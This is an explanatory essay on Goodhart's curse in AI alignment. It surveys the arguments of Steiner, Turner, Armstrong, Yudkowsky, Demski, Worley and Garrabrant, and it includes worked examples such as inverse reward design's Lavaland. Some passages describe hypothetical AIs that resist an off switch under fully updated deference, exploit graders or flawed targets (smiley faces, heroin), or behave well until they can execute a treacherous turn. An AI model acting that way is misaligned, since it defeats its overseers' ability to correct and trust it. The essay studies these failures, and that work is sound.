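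If there is no V, then "U differs from V" isn't a discovery about any particular AI. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the sequence, Steiner calls the usual picture "Absolute Goodhart". It makes human values an almost infinitely small target and treats every miss as bad, so teaching them to a machine seems doomed from the start. He instead proposes "Relative Goodhart", which compares one reasonable reading of a person's values with another. In this picture, an AI can still behave badly by interpreting people in ways they would object to, settling conflicts between readings in a way they dislike, or pushing the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

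A commenter on the first post replied that assuming a V exists favors the optimist. The argument is meant to show that optimizing a proxy goes wrong even in the easiest case, where a correct answer exists. If there is no correct answer, the difficulty remains or gets worse. The same commenter thought most of Steiner's points show that a person's values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist.

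The reply is right that the danger remains, but Steiner's objection does weaken the curse as a claim about slight imperfections in U. If many versions of V are acceptable, an AI needs to do well by only some of them, which Steiner describes as landing "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values" that people can reasonably be said to have. When U and V differ only slightly, there may then be no fact about whether the AI has gone wrong. The objection doesn't affect extreme cases like the molecular smiley faces, because no sensible interpretation of human happiness includes them.

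Steiner concludes that an AI should be cautious about taking the world into very unfamiliar conditions, where the acceptable readings diverge. A reader pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technology.

### Whether an agent looks for the highest score

The second premise is that the agent is a maximizer. In August 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued against it in an imaginary dialogue with Yudkowsky. Turner wrote Yudkowsky's lines himself and doesn't claim that Yudkowsky would endorse them.

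He begins with a raffle whose winner may choose one of n prizes. One is a book worth 10, whose value the winner can estimate with noise of standard deviation 1. The rest are widgets worth 1, estimated with noise of standard deviation 4. A winner who takes the prize with the highest estimate ends up with a widget about 12 per cent of the time when there are 10 prizes, 68 per cent when there are 100, and over 99 per cent when there are 1,000. With 1,000 prizes, the winner does hardly better than someone who picks blindly, but no worse, so the raffle is an example of optimization that barely helps but does no harm.

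Turner accepts this arithmetic but denies that a sensible agent would choose that way. He wants his brother to have a good life by his brother's own standards, yet his idea of those standards is surely imperfect. If enough optimization turned every imperfection into ruin, Turner would create a future his brother deeply regretted if he gradually became much older and cleverer. Turner finds this plainly false. He grants that if he rated a "trillion zillion" plans for improving himself and took the top one, the result might be worse than doing nothing. But he already knows this is a bad way to decide, so he wouldn't use it.

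One reader replied that introspection can't settle the matter, because Turner's sense that he would notice if he were going wrong is part of the same imperfect mind and also relies on a proxy for what his brother wants. The reader also suggested how Turner's prediction could be right without refuting Goodhart's curse. "Whatever my brother wants" is a fairly simple aim, and someone who holds it can correct his own mistakes as he learns more. Any error would then be in his current estimate of what his brother wants, not in the definition of the goal.

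Turner's version of Yudkowsky answers that people don't search hard enough to cause the curse's worst effects. Turner objects that nobody has said what "hard enough" means. He has a point, since without some measure of search strength, one could explain away any imperfect agent that turns out well by saying it searched too weakly.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner explains his objection more clearly by comparing an agent that wants diamonds with one that wants a high score from a grader, such as a very smart person's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. The second agent doesn't care about diamonds, and it benefits from finding plans that the grader overrates. Turner agrees that this agent is dangerous and thinks that trying to build a grader it couldn't fool is doomed. But he thinks training with an imperfect grader could plausibly produce the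 first kind of agent. An agent that wants diamonds gains nothing from a plan that merely looks good, and it has a reason to avoid ways of planning that would fool it.

His critics have two good replies. First, an agent that cares about diamonds still has to decide what counts as one. If it runs huge factories, an improvement of 0.001 per cent is worth having, so it may try to work out how many impurities a stone can contain and still be a diamond. It would then be testing borderline cases, where its concept of a diamond is most likely to differ from its designers'. Second, the agent decides for itself which plans are tricks, and it may consider something a clever idea that its designers would call a loophole.

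The other reply is that the selection may happen before the agent chooses. If an agent picks from only two or three plans, the process that produced those plans may already have selected for high U. Training does this by repeatedly changing a network in whatever direction raises U, so an agent that never searches for high scores may still be the product of months of such selection. Best-of-N sampling satisfies the premise by construction, because it generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

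Turner has since called the presentation of his dialogue somewhat confused, though when he published it he still thought there was a real problem with arguments that imperfect motives always end in ruin. He is right, since the four premises don't imply that they do. But the curse can arise without an agent that consciously ranks a trillion plans, because the strong selection for U that it requires can happen before the agent makes any decisions.

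### Proxies that turn out better than expected

Another alignment researcher, Stuart Armstrong, asks in *The reverse Goodhart problem* why anyone expects the error to point in the harmful direction. He notes that, by definition, maximizing U raises V by no more than maximizing V would. But that doesn't mean V eventually falls as the agent pushes U higher, and Armstrong constructs cases where the opposite happens.

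Take any U and V for which the second claim is true, and define a new true value:

V′ = 2U − V

In ordinary conditions U is close to V, so V′ is close to both. Suppose all three are about 5. Under heavy optimization U rises to 10 while V falls to 3, and V′ is then 20 − 3 = 17. Someone who cared about V′ would be delighted with this result. People who hold V and people who hold V′ would have seen the same good agreement with U in all their past experience, so they can't use that agreement to predict whether heavy optimization will bring disaster or a large gain.

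This undermines even the claim of disappointment, because U understates V′ for the option the agent chooses. The third premise must also assume that U does not systematically understate V′ where U is high.

Armstrong also offers a more natural case. Suppose someone wants to raise average welfare but uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. When that minimum becomes very high, the average must be at least as high, so the proxy is a cautious one. (He also mentions U = log V, but this is a weaker example. The logarithm leaves the ranking of options unchanged, so maximizing U and maximizing V lead to the same choice, as a reader noted.)

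Several readers thought V′ was a cheat because its definition contains U. One compared it to drawing the bullseye after firing the shot. Armstrong answered that U is assumed to be easy to define, so V′ is almost as easy to define as V. If people expect trouble with V but not with V′, it must be because of something they know about human values.

The most careful reply argues that, in general, two quantities that are correlated under familiar conditions need some cause to stay correlated elsewhere, and a powerful optimizer will usually leave familiar conditions behind. Gross domestic product and human flourishing have no such cause connecting them at the extremes, so pushing GDP ever higher should eventually let flourishing drift back towards its average. GDP and "twice GDP minus flourishing" do stay connected, because GDP appears in both. The laws of physics keep an object's mass correlated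 with its number of protons and neutrons over an enormous range, though the relationship would fail for a black hole.

This reply explains why V′ is a special case, but it doesn't show that harm follows. Even if V drifts back to its average over the strange conditions an optimizer might create, the designers are worse off only if that average is below what they have now. For human welfare it very probably is, because people need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, which most arrangements of matter don't provide. The four premises don't include this fact about human beings.

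## Why an AI that is unsure of its goal does not escape

An AI that is told its goal may be mistaken is still subject to Goodhart's curse. Its designers could program it to treat U as its best current estimate of V, and to improve that estimate as it learned more about people. On Arbital, Yudkowsky agrees that anyone would want this. But the designers would still have to define "treat U as an estimate of V" precisely enough for a machine to follow, and a powerful optimizer will find any mistake in that definition too.

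He therefore adds a third quantity, T, the formal target. T is whatever the designers have told the AI to estimate, in the hope that it equals V. It might be the verdict that a panel of a thousand people would give on a plan after a week of discussion. U is then the AI's prediction of that verdict, and the total error has two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V)

Learning shrinks U − T, because an AI that knows more about the panel predicts its verdicts better. T − V is the amount by which the panel overrates the plan, perhaps because of a slick presentation. Better prediction does not reduce this, and an AI that can predict the panel exactly also knows which presentations will persuade it. Even when T − V is large, the AI has correctly estimated T, as its designers told it to, so it has made no factual mistake.

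### The cat and the brain scan

In Yudkowsky's example, the designers define human values in some particular way by reference to human brains. Early on, the AI knows little about brains, so it is very unsure which actions are best under T. Brains produce behaviour, so anything people say or do is evidence about T. If someone warns the AI that killing the family cat would be bad, it learns something about T and leaves the cat alone.

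Later the AI scans a human brain with molecular nanotechnology and learns everything its definition refers to. By that definition, the best outcome is feeding people heroin, because that is what their brains want most. People shout "stop!" The young AI would have treated the shout as evidence about T, but the mature AI already knows everything about their brains that T depends on, so it learns nothing new about T and carries on.

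T was wrong from the beginning, and only the AI's ignorance kept it away from the heroin. A young AI with a good T would also have spared the cat, so the designers could not have told the two AIs apart by testing how they responded to warnings. The heroin definition is deliberately crude, and a competent designer would avoid it, but the same problem arises whenever T differs from V somewhere important and the AI eventually becomes sure of T there.

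### Caution as a safeguard

A more careful design would give the AI a probability distribution over possible utility functions, which alignment researchers call moral uncertainty. The AI would use this distribution to avoid options that might be terrible.

The uncertainty doesn't produce this caution by itself. If the AI gives probability pᵢ to each possible goal Uᵢ and maximizes the average, the value of an option x is

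p₁U₁(x) + p₂U₂(x) + … + pₙUₙ(x)

which is just another utility function. As Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out, planning with the average ignores the uncertainty that they had worked to obtain. They therefore made their AI averse to risk as well.

They tested it in a simulated world called Lavaland, where a robot crosses a grid towards a target. The designer expects only dirt and grass, and writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalizes grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this function as evidence of what she wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a given U if it produces good behaviour on the map she had in mind:

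P(U | V) ∝ exp(β × average V earned on the training map by a robot that follows U)

The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over V. The training map has no lava, so goals that differ only in how they treat lava lead to the same behaviour there. Her reward function therefore gives the robot no information about lava.

Suppose the robot's estimates of the value of crossing a lava square range from −10 to +10, with an average of 0, and a shortcut through one such square saves 3 points of travel. A robot that maximizes the average takes the shortcut. A robot that scores each route by the worst plausible goal goes around, because under that goal the shortcut would leave it 7 points worse off. The robot in the experiments used a worst-case rule of this kind.

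On test maps that were 5 per cent lava, the cautious robot drove into lava less often than one that followed the reward function literally. It did so even with no lava sensor, only 50 noisy readings whose pattern depended on the terrain. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was quite likely to label some lava as target. The cautious robot had to infer what the designer wanted from terrain the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to work out where the reward was uncertain.

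In Lavaland, the robot's uncertainty is a good guide to where the reward function is wrong, because the only flaw is something the designer left out. If the designer had been consistently wrong about grass, which the training map does contain, the robot would have been confident and wrong about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors by the designer to future work.

Yudkowsky's objection concerns this other kind of error. Caution protects people only where the AI's estimate of the uncertainty between U and T is a good guide to the real gap between U and V. The estimate is therefore also a proxy, and a wide search will find the places where it fails. Suppose a million plans exploit some flaw in T and score higher than any plan that doesn't. If caution rules out 99.9 per cent of them, the AI will still pick one of the remaining thousand.

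A bad plan can get through because the AI has misjudged how uncertain it is about T, or because it is rightly sure of T but T is far from V. As the AI learns, it should get better at catching the first kind of plan, but it also loses doubts that had been holding back the second kind. Yudkowsky concludes that caution may not scale to superintelligence.

Risk aversion also has drawbacks when it works. A robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason. Risk aversion also requires a reference point. If the designers count some action as worth exactly zero under every possible goal, the worst-case rule prefers that action to anything that even one goal rates below zero, so their choice of zero can decide what the robot does when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the average behaviour on the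 training map worked best. They suspect this was because the test maps looked much like the training map.

### Doubt that never goes away

The AI lost its caution because the brain scan removed its doubt. The designers could instead choose a T that even a superintelligence could never pin down. But Yudkowsky argues that if no evidence can reduce the AI's uncertainty, human protests can't either, so the AI has no reason to heed "stop!" even early in its development.

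The designers could accept this and rely on risk aversion alone. If the AI stayed permanently unsure among a broad enough range of goals, one of those goals would resemble V, and the AI would avoid whatever was bad by that goal's standard. But almost any large action is terrible by some conceivable standard, so an AI cautious enough to be safe might never act. The designers would then be tempted to switch the caution off in cases that seemed safe, and the AI's search would find the flaws in their definition of "safe".

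The claim about protests is a matter of logic, but the rest is a practical worry. There may be a middle course in which the AI gradually becomes less uncertain and asks questions as it goes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a difficulty for this approach too. The article is about whether a morally uncertain AI would let people switch it off. Suppose the AI has narrowed its possible goals to two, which it considers equally likely to be right. Pursuing either one would achieve 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so acting now has an expected value of 50. People know which goal is right and would achieve 60 without the AI. The AI therefore prefers to let them switch it off, even though it is much better than they are at pursuing a known goal.

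But the AI could also stay on, watch people until it knows better which goal is right, and then act. Even if it ended up only 70 per cent sure, staying on would be worth 70, so it resists the off switch. A sufficiently intelligent AI can foresee this before it has learned anything. The article is therefore more pessimistic than the story of the brain scan, in which the AI's ignorance protects people for a while.

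If T equals V, this resistance does people little harm, because the AI goes on to do what they want better than they could. According to the article, a definition that reliably led the AI to V would solve the whole problem, but as of 2017 every formal proposal for one had quickly failed. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a comic example of what happens when T differs from V. An AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, while its makers believe it is serving human preferences. It is not quite sure which colour people like most, but more evidence about them would only help it choose a better colour.

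### Whether the right goal is among the hypotheses

The paperclip AI fails because it assigns zero prior probability to the hypothesis that people don't want paperclips. Evidence cannot correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

Several proposals assume that this problem does not arise. In 2016, four of the five researchers who later developed inverse reward design proposed what are now called assistance games. In these games, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it, and the robot learns about it from what the person does. The game's definition specifies the set of possible reward functions, which includes the true one, so T and V cannot differ within the model.

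Inverse reward design doesn't guarantee this, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it will not work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their robot considers only rewards that are weighted sums of what it observes. If it saw terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no such sum would describe what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on this work, states only one assumption about the set of true rewards, that the AI has a prior over it and can feasibly compute an approximate posterior. That makes the calculation possible, but the answer can still be wrong if the set leaves out V.

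The alignment researcher Abram Demski examined the assumption in the 2019 post *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning removes the disappointment caused by random noise in the proxy. Bayesian reasoning, like Smith and Winkler's correction, depends on having the right prior, and more evidence may not make up for a wrong one. If every hypothesis a Bayesian considers is wrong, they can keep overestimating even after seeing many estimates turn out too high.

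Demski thinks calibration deals with noise better. A calibrated system compares its past predictions with what happened and corrects any consistent bias. If options that it rated above 0.99 turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, it lowers its ratings of such options, even if none of its hypotheses explains why. But this requires a record of similar cases, and the system has rarely encountered extreme options. Someone also has to measure the outcomes in terms of V, or the system will only become well calibrated about T.

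Even an AI that considers V may sacrifice it. Suppose it has five equally likely hypotheses, and one of them is V. Option A scores 10 under all five. Option B scores 20 under the four wrong hypotheses and 0 under V. The averages are 10 for A and 16 for B, so the AI chooses B and people get nothing they value. Demski stresses that a hypothesis's weight sets the rate at which the AI trades it off against the others. A weight of 20 per cent doesn't reserve 20 per cent of the world's resources for V. If every hypothesis scores outcomes from 0 to 1, V needs a weight above one half to guarantee that the AI's choice scores above 0 under V.

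Stuart Armstrong replied that this depends on how much people stand to lose. If human life goes badly wrong whenever some vital ingredient is missing, option B's value under V might be −100 instead of 0. The average for B is then −4, and the AI chooses A. So an AI that knows losses of this kind are steep has a reason to hedge. Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that hedging gains nothing in other cases. For example, if only one of several levers gives a reward and the AI never sees the results, it can do no better than pull the one most likely to do so.

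Another commenter argued that the AI should stop and ask if even one plausible hypothesis rates a plan very badly. Demski answered that asking uses resources, and that eventually the AI will be unable to get any evidence that distinguishes between the remaining hypotheses. From then on, it optimizes their average as hard as it can. He expects the plans with the highest average scores to be unfamiliar ones. People have given feedback on familiar plans, so the hypotheses give those fairly similar scores, but an unfamiliar plan may score extremely high under most hypotheses and terribly under the rest.

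The 2023 *AISC team report*, from a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, takes a similar view. An AI with perfect beliefs about V would avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allowed. In practice, priors are hard to specify, and the designers usually have little data on the actions that look best, so the AI must rely on its prior where that prior is least reliable.

The same commenter also suggested the weaker requirement that each plan V forbids also be forbidden by at least one hypothesis, even if V itself is not among them. This would protect people from an AI that rejected any plan forbidden by any hypothesis, but not from one that averaged over the hypotheses. The requirement is easier to meet than including V, since many crude hypotheses could together forbid all the plans that V does. But each added hypothesis also rules out some good plans, and with enough hypotheses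 the AI is back to doing nothing.

Armstrong ensures that the correct utility function is among the AI's possibilities by defining it as the output of a stated procedure, which builds the function from observations of people and some assumptions about how to interpret them. In Yudkowsky's terms, however, this only guarantees that the AI considers T. It is still an open question whether the procedure's output is what people want.

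### What an AI gains from knowing Goodhart's law

In another post from 2019, *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong asks how an AI should behave if all it knows about its proxy is that Goodhart's law applies. Let W = V − U be the amount by which the proxy understates the true value. (His post swaps the letters U and V.) If the AI considers every possible error as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel, and the expected value of V for any plan is U. So an AI that knows its proxy is imperfect, but not in which direction, still maximizes the proxy.

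But people who invoke Goodhart's law usually mean that maximizing the proxy does harm. Let m be the plan with the highest proxy score and d some default plan, such as doing nothing. The claim of harm is that V(d) > V(m). Substituting V = U + W gives

W(d) − W(m) > U(m) − U(d) ≥ 0

Errors that satisfy this inequality are no longer symmetric, because the proxy must overrate m relative to d by more than m's lead in proxy score. A more powerful AI can reach a higher score, which makes this lead larger, so the inequality rules out more possible errors for a powerful AI than for a weak one.

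Suppose d scores 0 on the proxy, m scores 10, and a third plan scores 9.9, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 10. At first the AI expects each plan to be worth its score, so it chooses m. It then learns that d is actually better than m, which lowers its estimate for m to 0.8 and raises its estimate for d to 9.2. Its estimate for the third plan stays at 9.9, so it chooses that plan, though the plan may differ only trivially from m.

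A commenter on the post made this objection in general terms, saying that unless the AI knows something about the structure of W, it will find a different plan that also scores extremely well and that the new fact doesn't affect. If the third plan had exactly the same error as m, its estimate would fall to 0.7 and the AI would stay with the default. The AI therefore needs to know which plans are likely to share a flaw. Armstrong writes that even the bare fact of Goodhart's law "dramatically reduces" the problem. That seems too strong, though he also says the AI would need other information to find V.

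Another commenter showed that even quite detailed knowledge may not tell the AI when to stop. Suppose people value x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so nobody has noticed that it matters and the proxy is x alone. At the start x is 2 and the true value is 22. Unknown to everyone, x and y draw on the same limited resources and cannot add up to more than 20. As the AI raises x to 10, the true value rises to 30. Any further increase in x lowers y by the same amount, and when x reaches 20 the true value is down to 20, lower than at the start. If the resources had been fully used from the beginning, the AI should never have raised x, and if they were unlimited, it should never stop. An AI that knew its proxy had left out one good thing, and that some limit might apply, still couldn't tell which of these situations it was in.

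### Whether the curse rules out whole classes of alignment scheme

G Gordon Worley draws the most sweeping conclusion from the curse. In a 2018 paper, he assumes that advanced AI will probably turn out either very well or catastrophically. Trusting a scheme that fails is then far worse than rejecting one that would have worked, so Worley wants researchers to choose assumptions that make misplaced trust less likely.

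By that standard, assuming that the AI has no mind looks safer. Methods that work on its algorithms or behaviour should succeed whether or not it is conscious, whereas "philosophical" methods, which engage with how it understands the world, require it to have a mind. Worley argues that Goodhart's curse reverses this conclusion. People who adjust an AI's algorithms keep the changes that make it look aligned, and an AI that learns values by observing people keeps the model that best fits their behaviour. Both select on a proxy, so both will "reliably" produce an AI that departs from human values. He concludes that researchers should assume that the AI is conscious, despite the extra risk.

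In his 2019 post, *Goodhart’s Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, he lists the schemes he expects to fail, including assistance games and inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers people's goals from their behaviour. He is less sure about debate, in which AIs argue and a person judges, and about HCH, in which a person answers hard questions with help from simulated copies of themselves.

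All these schemes select on something other than V, as Worley says, but this alone doesn't show that they fail. One commenter observed that the curse also applies to buying apples at a grocery store. Another imagined an AI that can tell which of two plans is better but never estimates how good either one is, so it can't be disappointed by the result. It would still choose the same plans as an ordinary AI with the same goal, and if the goal were wrong it would do just as much harm. Disappointment is therefore a poor test of whether a scheme is safe. Worley replied that he suspected something like the curse would still affect such an AI, but he knew of no proof.

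His preference for conscious AI doesn't follow either. People who tried to align a conscious AI by reasoning with it would still have to judge from outside whether they had succeeded, and they would keep whatever appeared to work, which is also selection on a proxy. The 2019 post includes the question of whether there is any hope if merely choosing based on an observation causes the curse. If there isn't, the curse is as much a problem for philosophical methods as for the others.

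Worley told a commenter that mild optimization, which means deliberately searching less hard, would help only if it put a finite limit on how far the AI could stray. This came closer to the real issue, because a limit on the error also limits the loss. But to show that failure is reliable, Worley would need evidence that the errors are large within the AI's reach, and he offers none. He relies partly on a separate expectation that AI will improve too quickly for people to notice a problem and correct it. Given how much he thinks is at stake, he can reasonably refuse to trust any scheme that lacks a proven limit, but he would then have to refuse the schemes for conscious AI as well.

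## Four mechanisms behind one name, and how the idea entered the literature

Worley treats Goodhart's curse as another name for "regressional Goodharting", which is roughly the optimizer's curse applied to a proxy. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined that term for one of several ways optimizing a proxy can fail. He began by analysing Yudkowsky's claim, but later versions of his analysis mention neither Yudkowsky nor Goodhart's curse.

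### From three levels to four types

Garrabrant's first attempt, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, was online by 3 October 2017. It opens with Yudkowsky's claim that neutral optimization of U selects for upward divergences from V, and proposes three mechanisms behind it. At the first level, U is V plus noise, so selecting for high U also selects for noise. At the second, U and V are correlated on average but not among the options with the highest U. At the third, another agent deliberately makes U misleading.

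In his toy example of the second level, U is a whole number drawn at random from 0 to 1,000, and V equals U, except that V is 0 when U is 1,000. The correlation between them is 0.994. Someone who draws 10 numbers and keeps the one with the highest U gets a V of about 900 on average, and with 100 draws the average is about 895. With 1,000 draws it falls to about 370, and with 10,000 it is practically zero, because the draws almost always include 1,000. A high correlation therefore gives little assurance about what a thorough search will find.

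Garrabrant later marked this post as deprecated and recommended its replacement, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which he published on 30 December 2017. The three levels became regressional, extremal and adversarial Goodhart, and he added a fourth type, causal Goodhart. He also gave advice on reducing each type. The new post starts from Charles Goodhart's sentence about statistical regularities and covers any proxy that people optimize, whether or not a powerful AI is involved.

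In 2018 Garrabrant and David Manheim, a policy researcher, turned the post into a short paper. They wrote simple models for the four types and divided three of the types into subtypes. They also changed what counts as a failure. Yudkowsky's claim is about the option that the agent picks, whose U probably exceeds its V. For Manheim and Garrabrant, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse.

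The correlation between a proxy U and the true value V can weaken sharply even while selecting for higher U still raises V. Suppose U and V follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. Among options more than 2 standard deviations above average on U, the correlation is only about 0.19. But those options are on average 1.2 standard deviations above average on V, and stricter selection raises this further.

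### How to tell the four apart

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when U = V + X, where X is noise, so that selecting for high U also selects for high X. Height is a fair guide to basketball ability, but Garrabrant notes that the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and that a random 7-foot person in their twenties would probably not be as good. Under this mechanism, the relationship between U and V among ordinary options still holds at high values of U, so anyone who has worked out how much V to expect for each value of U will also be right on average about the selected options.

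**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when options with an extreme U differ in kind from the ordinary options in which people observed the link between U and V. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. A formula fitted to ordinary players would have wrongly predicted that he would be superb, and this failure of prediction distinguishes the extremal type from the regressional. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the difference between the two types to that between interpolation and extrapolation.

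Under Garrabrant's test, extremal Goodhart disappears when U and V follow correlated bell curves without limits, but regressional Goodhart remains. Extremal Goodhart returns if the possible options are limited. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and every option must satisfy U² + V² ≤ 16, with both measured in standard deviations. The average V is 1.6 at U = 2 and about 2.1 at U = 3. Beyond that, the limit lowers the average V to about 1.7 at U = 3.5 and 0.75 at U = 3.9. At the highest possible U, which is 4, V can only be 0, no better than an average option.

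Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. One is a proxy based on too simple a model, such as the straight line that Bastani and colleagues fitted to a tent-shaped outcome. The other is a change of regime, where even a correct model of ordinary conditions stops applying. For example, an instrument may read wind speeds accurately up to its design limit and too low above it.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when U and V are correlated but raising U does not raise V. Someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players tend to be tall, and take up basketball. Selecting for high U instead of intervening to raise it is a way to test for this. Choosing people by basketball skill would produce a fairly tall group, even though training people to play would not make them grow.

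The paper describes three ways this can happen. A regulator can act on a shared cause of U and V, on a link in the chain from V to U, or on the measure itself. It can happen even if the regulator understood the system correctly beforehand. For example, wind speeds may be an accurate guide to where windmills will work well, until someone builds so many in one place that they slow the wind.

In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, and he thought such errors were easy to avoid. Manheim disagrees in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, arguing that causal mistakes by AI agents are a harder problem than people usually realize. Garrabrant's view fits a program that picks one answer from a list, since picking an answer doesn't change it, but an agent that acts in the world is more like the windmill builder.

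**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent with a different goal, W, which competes with V for the same resources. The agent knows that someone is selecting for U and arranges for high U to coincide with high W. Garrabrant's example is an aspiring professional player who lies about his height. One test for this type is whether the failure would remain if nobody affected by the measure knew about it. Employers can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping their measures secret, though Garrabrant doubts this would work against a superintelligence.

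The agent may not need to falsify anything. In one of the paper's models, U = V + X, where X is noise that averages zero, and the agent first narrows the options to those where W × X is large. Among these, W and X have the same sign. The regulator then selects for high U, which favours a positive X and so gives the agent a high W. (Manheim and Garrabrant let X have any mean, but their claim that W and W × X are uncorrelated before the regulator acts is true only if the mean is zero.) They treat bounties like the one on cobras separately, because there the agent pursues U for the regulator's reward.

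Several types can occur together. For example, an adversary who cannot rig every option may need to rig only the few with the highest U, because a strong optimizer chooses only from those.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the types tend to appear in a rough order as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. This is plausible for a search inside a computer, but it doesn't fit human institutions well. A single mistaken policy is enough for causal Goodhart, and players will exaggerate their height as soon as teams ask for it.

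### Which of them Yudkowsky's argument covers

Yudkowsky's argument includes regressional Goodhart, since the optimizer's curse is one of its two ingredients. But Worley is wrong to equate Goodhart's curse with regressional Goodhart, because Yudkowsky's example of an AI that maximizes smiles as a stand-in for happiness is extremal Goodhart. The table uses invented figures for three worlds but keeps Yudkowsky's guess that the happiest world would contain about 10⁻³⁰ of all possible smiles.

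| World | Smiles (U) | Happiness (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10¹⁰ | 50 |
| People as happy as they can be | 10¹² | 100 |
| Space filled with molecular smiley faces | 10⁴² | 0 |

The third world has by far the most smiles and no happiness, although anyone who compared only the first two would conclude that more smiles mean more happiness.

In this example, maximizing happiness (V) also increases smiles (U), but maximizing smiles destroys happiness. This is probably because happy people smile, whereas an AI can make vastly more smiles if it doesn't have to make anyone happy. The Arbital page treats the asymmetry as a hint about when the curse applies, but doesn't work out the condition. Two correlated bell curves don't show this asymmetry, because selecting for either quantity raises the other.

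The asymmetry also makes a bad proxy hard to detect. Designers might check U by scoring outcomes they already know to be good, and U would pass because the happy world scores a hundred times higher than today's. To find the flaw, they would have to check whether the outcomes with the highest U are good, which they can't do without first thinking of molecular smiley faces.

Smiles can also fail as a proxy in the causal way. A drug that froze people's faces in a grin would raise U without raising V, even at ordinary numbers of smiles. That failure goes away if the AI only picks the most cheerful-looking of several existing crowds. But an AI that merely selected from all possible arrangements of matter would still choose the molecular faces.

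A reader's comment, posted under both the Arbital page and Garrabrant's first post, connects the curse with adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted until a neural network misjudges them. If U is a network's estimate of a quality such as happiness, a search over inputs with very many adjustable parts can find one that scores high without having that quality. The commenter suggests that the two bell curves don't go wrong in this way because they offer the search nothing so flexible to adjust. (Despite the name, such an input needs no adversary, since an ordinary search for high U can find it.)

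Both of Yudkowsky's illustrations of Goodhart's law, the accountants and the programmers, are adversarial, but his AI isn't, because it optimizes U neutrally. Garrabrant counts the "treacherous turn" as adversarial Goodhart. An AI does what people want while it is too weak to take over and then pursues its own goal, so good behaviour in training is a misleading proxy for good behaviour forever. He included this case in his first post, so his account of the curse was broader than Yudkowsky's from the beginning. *Embedded Agency* offers a way to connect the two accounts, since a large enough space of possible programs will contain some that scheme, and a neutral search for high U may select one.

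The AI that gives people heroin, because its formal target T defines their values that way, is harder to classify. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a similar case, in which an AI meant to satisfy human preferences gives people a drug that makes them want only the drug. They suggest this might be extremal or causal, but leave open whether it is a fifth type.

### Whether to choose the highest score

For purely regressional Goodhart, Garrabrant writes that "you still want to choose the option with the largest proxy value." The score will be too high, but he expects that option to be better on average than any with a lower score.

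This is correct if the errors follow the same bell curve for every option and the chooser has no other information to tell the options apart, because the Bayesian correction then leaves the ranking unchanged. It no longer holds when some scores are noisier than others. In Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, where the actions with the noisiest scores were also the worst, picking the highest score did worse than choosing at random, and the correction reversed the choice.

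One could defend the advice by saying that such cases are not purely regressional. If the noisiest options dominate the top of the ranking, the high scorers differ in kind from ordinary options, as in extremal Goodhart. But the advice would then help only someone who already knows that the errors are similar throughout, which no one can learn from a list of scores alone.

Errors of equal size aren't quite sufficient either, as an example in *Embedded Agency* shows. V follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and U is either V + 10 or V − 10, with equal probability. An option with U = 9 almost certainly has V = −1, while one with U = −7 almost certainly has V = 3. Ranking by U puts the worse option first, but a Bayesian who knows how the noise works can recover V almost exactly.

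In this example, ranking by U wastes information but does no harm. How far it falls short of the Bayesian's choice depends on the number of options. With ten, the option with the highest U has an average V of about 1.1, compared with 1.5 for the Bayesian's choice. With a thousand, the averages are about 3.0 and 3.2, because roughly half the options have the upward error and the best of those is nearly as good as the best overall.

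In May 2023 Drake Thomas posted *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which describes a more serious exception. If very large errors are common enough, average V can rise under light selection and then fall back to its unselected level as selection gets stronger, even when the errors are independent of V and have the same distribution for every option. Choosing the option with the highest score is then no better on average than choosing at random, although choosing one with a moderately high score would have helped.

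### What later authors cited

The four types became much better known than the claim they were meant to explain. *Goodhart Taxonomy* doesn't mention Yudkowsky, and the paper by Manheim and Garrabrant cites that post but not the Arbital page. *Embedded Agency* cites six other Arbital articles by Yudkowsky but relies on Manheim and Garrabrant for Goodhart's law. A reader who traced the references back from a recent paper would probably never reach *Goodhart's Curse*.

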